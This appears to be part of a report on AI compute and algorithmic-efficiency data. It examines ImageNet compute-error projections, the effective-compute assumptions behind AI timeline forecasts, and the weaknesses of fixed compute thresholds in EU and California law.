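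Repeating Patel and Han's experiment with larger training runs would show how much recipes and data contribute at scale. Ideally, it would include several versions of each year's data, because their results depend heavily on which collection represents a year. Scoring the models on unrelated tests, such as coding and general knowledge, would show which gains are specific to one kind of question. Extending the grid from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP would require a thousand times as much compute for each of the largest runs, but even a few combinations of the oldest and newest recipes and data would be informative.

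To test for the effect of leaked questions, researchers could write new ones, keep them private and give them to old and new models at the same time. This is practical for any model whose weights are still available. Ho and colleagues tested 25 language models themselves for their 2024 study, though on public text. If newer models had a smaller advantage over older ones on the private questions than on the public ones, leakage or training for the test would be the likely reason.

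Databases could also record the compute for pre-training, post-training, experiments and any teacher model in separate fields. Analysts could then calculate the efficiency gain with and without each part. At present, most of these fields would have to stay blank.

Whitfill proposes addressing selection bias by assigning compute or algorithms at random in experiments, or by finding events that change how much compute developers use without changing the quality of their methods. A sudden chip shortage may not qualify, because it also gives developers more reason to look for efficient methods.

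## Forecasts and policy built on the data

Despite these problems, researchers have used compute data to predict what future AI systems will cost and when they will arrive, and legislators have used it to decide which systems to regulate.

### The price of a lower error rate

Thompson and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of error and compute for 80 ImageNet classifiers:

log(1 / error) = α + β × log(compute)

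They found β to be about 0.08, so halving the error takes about 5,800 times as much compute (2^(1/0.08)). They report a factor of more than 5,000, with a 95% interval of 1,500 to 17,500. Their less rounded value of β, 0.082, gives about 4,700.

Another version of the regression also accounts for each network's year. In this version, three years of better algorithms lower the error as much as a tenfold increase in compute. The compute needed to reach a given error therefore falls 2.2-fold a year, halving about every 11 months. Erdil and Besiroglu later estimated a similar halving time of nine months from an enlarged version of the same data.

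With the year held fixed, halving the error takes about 46,000 times as much compute. The 5,000-fold figure is lower because networks with more compute also tended to be newer and to use better methods, so it reflects the progress of the whole field rather than what a developer would gain by buying more chips.

To project the compute needed for 5% error, Thompson and colleagues extended two curves fitted to hardware burden. On the power-law curve, every halving of the error multiplies compute by the same factor. On the exponential curve, every equal rise in 1/error does so, which makes low error rates far more expensive. They published the projections in 2020 and revised them in 2022:

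| | Thompson and colleagues, 2020 | Thompson and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest error at the time | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| Compute for 5% error, power law | 10^28 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Cost, power law | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Compute for 5% error, exponential | 10^36 FLOP | 10^30 FLOP |
| Cost, exponential | $10^19 | $10^14 |

Under the power law, the projected increase in compute needed to get from the best existing network to 5% error fell from about 100,000-fold to 567-fold in two years. On a logarithmic scale, half of that drop came from the lower starting error and half from a lower estimate of the exponent, which fell from about 14 to 10.8. The projections for finding names in text were even less stable. The projected compute for 2% error fell from 10^52 to 10^39 FLOP, and the later figure is based on only 12 models.

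Forecasts depend on the shape of the fitted curve as much as on the data. In their regression table, Thompson and colleagues also test a line on which each tenfold increase in compute lowers the ImageNet error by 3.3 percentage points. They call this form exponential too, but it implies that reducing the error from 9% to 5% would take only about 16 times as much compute, rather than a million times. The line can't hold for long, since it reaches zero error at about 10 million times AlexNet's compute, but it fits the existing networks reasonably well.

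### What happened to the 5% target

Published classifiers still seem to have ImageNet error rates above 5%. *OmniVec2* (2025) reports its system's ImageNet accuracy as 93.6% in one place and 89.3% in another, so the system's error is at least 6.4%.

Developers have meanwhile passed the projected compute. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took five times the 10^26 FLOP on the power-law curve. But Grok 4 is a language model, so its training doesn't test a projection about image classifiers.

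Thompson and colleagues thought their targets would be too expensive for anyone to reach. They were too pessimistic about 10^26 FLOP. Renting enough H100 time to perform that much computation at peak speed would cost about $84 million, a twelfth of the projected $1 billion, at the $3 an hour that nanochat's contributors paid per chip in 2026.

ImageNet accuracy turned out to be a poor target. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 photographs used to measure it and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Of these photographs, 1,886 show none of the benchmark's 1,000 kinds of object. Among the other 48,114, the original label is wrong for 4,150, or 8.6%.

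A system that always named something in the photograph would therefore have an error rate of 8.6% against the original labels. EVA-02, the best network that Volkov and colleagues tested, has an error rate of 8.7%. To reach 5%, a network would have to reproduce at least two fifths of the wrong labels. EVA-02 probably reproduces some of them already, since it gave a corrected label for only about a third of the disputed photographs.

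### Controlled experiments or published results

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, criticized the regression when the paper first appeared in July 2020. He objected that Thompson and colleagues had collected scattered results from unrelated papers and ignored a large literature of controlled experiments, in which researchers enlarge one design and measure the effect precisely. Networks from different papers vary in design, training data and tuning as well as compute.

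A commenter in a thread on "The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" replied that the paper did cite some of this work. Branwen answered that those citations were in the 2022 revision, two years after his criticism, and the commenter conceded the point.

In that revision, Thompson and colleagues defend their use of results from the whole field. They argue that researchers who experiment on their own models can study only the designs they choose to build, so they miss innovations made elsewhere.

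They also argue that experiments with smaller versions of a good model can be misleading. A model that became useless when trained with one FLOP less would seem to improve enormously with compute, but only because the smaller version was broken. They suspect a milder version of this problem in NASNet, a family of image networks whose published results imply that compute rises with only the 5.3rd power of performance. If that held at larger sizes, a NASNet with as much compute as one of the largest image models would have an error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points below the record. They take the absence of such a network as strong evidence that NASNet doesn't scale that well, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest because perhaps nobody has tried to build one.

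Branwen's objection is right about the effect of compute itself. Adding just the year to the regression raises the estimated increase in compute needed to halve the error from 5,000-fold to 46,000-fold, and other differences between the networks could matter as much. The reply is a reasonable case for using field-wide data to predict the field's best score, but that prediction assumes that researchers will keep finding improvements at the old rate.

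The approaches can also give similar results. The exponent is 12.3 for the EfficientNet family, which Tan and Le enlarged step by step, and Thompson and colleagues get 12.2 for the field. Both exponents are based on compute per network pass.

### What the effective-compute product assumes

Hernandez and Brown estimate, under several assumptions, that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018 (a 300,000-fold increase in compute times a 25-fold gain in efficiency). They do not forecast costs or dates.

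The factor of 300,000 applies by definition, because Hernandez and Brown consider only abilities that came from training runs near the 2018 maximum, such as AlphaZero's play at Go. The factor of 25 is ShuffleNet v2's efficiency gain over AlexNet. Applying it to Go or translation assumes that better methods helped those tasks about as much as they helped image recognition. Hernandez and Brown think 25 is probably too low.

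Multiplying also assumes that efficiency gains don't depend on scale, which the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues call into question. If the gains do depend on scale, they would slow down when compute stopped growing, and a forecaster couldn't treat compute growth and efficiency gains as independent trends.

An error in the efficiency figure matters fairly little for 2012 to 2018 because, on a logarithmic scale, the 25-fold efficiency gain makes up only a fifth of the 7.5-million-fold growth in effective compute. Chips improving at the pace of Moore's law contribute about an eighth, and higher spending and more chips per run contribute the other two thirds. With compute now growing fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, efficiency would account for nearly 60% of the growth.

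### Efficiency rates in AI timelines

Forecasts of when AI will reach some ability can use the same product. A forecaster estimates how much more effective compute the ability needs, then divides by the expected growth rate, working in logarithms. Suppose an ability needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, and physical compute keeps growing fivefold a year. The table uses the threefold rate common in earlier analyses, together with Anson Ho's best guess of 10-fold and range of 2 to 50 for Epoch AI:

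| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Growth after three years | Time to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 4.0 years |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 3,400-fold | 3.4 years |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 125,000-fold | 2.4 years |
| 50-fold | 250-fold | 16 million-fold | 1.7 years |

The growth after three years varies 16,000-fold across the range, but the arrival date varies by only 2.3 years. For a forecast like this, the guess that the ability needs 10,000 times more effective compute may cause more error than the efficiency rate. If the ability needs a million times more, the wait at the 10-fold efficiency rate rises from 2.4 years to 3.5.

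Ho checks his rate against pairs of models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU with the same training compute, which implies that efficiency rose 2-fold to 5-fold a year. If efficiency rose 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds that hard to explain by differences in their algorithms alone.

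Efficiency rates matter more in the debate over a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own methods faster and faster without more chips. Analysts estimate the returns to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If that number is above one, each round of improvement speeds up the next, but if it is below one, progress slows down. Published estimates include values above and below one.

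In the simplest version, the returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson object that some estimates are based on efficiency gains of only threefold a year, which Ho agrees is too low. Using tenfold gains, with the same growth in effort, multiplies the returns by ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1. An estimate of 0.6, which implies a fizzle, would become 1.26, which implies an explosion.

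Scale dependence, by contrast, would make an explosion less likely. If most past gains came from methods that help only in larger runs, automated researchers with a fixed number of chips couldn't repeat them. Ho calls this argument suggestive but considers the evidence shaky, and he doesn't know which correction is larger. The efficiency data therefore can't show whether an explosion would happen, but a forecast that uses the threefold rate without either correction is hard to defend.

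### Fixed compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold is a simple rule for deciding who must comply with a law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes it as comparing a quantity, such as training FLOP, with a set value. The EU's value is 10^25 FLOP and California's is 10^26.

As algorithms improve, 10^25 FLOP is enough to train a more capable model each year. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then t years after the law was written, 10^25 FLOP can train a model that would originally have needed g^t × 10^25 FLOP. The last column of this table shows when a single machine with eight H100 chips could train a model that matches the original 10^25-FLOP model. Running for a year at 40% utilization, such a machine supplies about 10^23 FLOP.

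| Yearly fall in compute | Effective compute of a model at the threshold after three years | Time until a 10^25 FLOP model matches an original 10^26 FLOP model | Time until eight chips suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 9 times the original | 3.1 years | 6.2 years |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 216 times | 15 months | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold (*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*) | 216,000 times | 7 months | 13 months |

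The bottom row is an extreme case, and nobody has shown that such a rate could last three years. If gains depend on scale, small training runs benefit less, so the last column may also be too fast in every row.

*The Closing Window* (2026) uses a similar range, from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, to argue that governments would have to keep lowering a threshold meant to catch catastrophically dangerous models. Eventually developers could train such models on small clusters that nobody monitors, and limits on compute would stop working.

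Growing budgets create pressure to raise the threshold instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the training compute of leading systems has doubled about every six months while the threshold has stayed the same. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure ranges from 61 to 528, depending on how optimistic the assumptions about investment are. Many compute figures are missing, so public data may not show whether the 2027 projection was right.

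A regulator can't use one compute threshold to track both a fixed set of abilities and the largest training runs. The EU would have to lower its threshold to about 10^24 FLOP at the slow rate, or 5 × 10^19 at the fast rate, to keep covering the same abilities for three years, but raise it to about 10^27 to keep pace with the largest runs.

Developers can also make a model more capable without crossing the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a trained model, and using more compute for inference. Extra inference requires no training compute, and no existing threshold covers it.

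According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the laws also rely on developers' own figures, with no independent way to check them. Even an honest figure can depend on how the compute is counted. Epoch AI found that the two main methods differed by a factor of up to 1.7. A gap that large could put the same training run at 8 × 10^24 FLOP by one method and 1.4 × 10^25 by the other, on either side of the EU's threshold.

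Defenders of compute thresholds accept that compute is an imperfect measure of risk. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that compute is still objective and measurable, and that it lets regulators act before there is a model to test. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a high threshold spares everyone else from having to comply. It also says the 10^26 threshold should rise over time.

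This is a good argument for using thresholds to find the companies most likely to produce new abilities. It works less well for abilities that stay dangerous after they become cheap to develop. Ho's example is a model that could help novices develop biological weapons, and that novices might soon be able to train themselves. Raising the threshold would exempt such models from the law just as more people became able to build them.

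SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have used a training cost of $100 million as a threshold. A dollar threshold corresponds to more FLOP as chips get cheaper, but like a fixed FLOP threshold, it doesn't adjust for better algorithms.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* responds to the objection that compute thresholds go out of date by noting that the European Commission can revise the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold and add other benchmarks through a delegated act, without full parliamentary approval. How often the Commission would need to revise the threshold depends on how fast efficiency improves. A tenfold improvement takes about three years on the slow estimate, but only 15 months if efficiency grows 6-fold a year.
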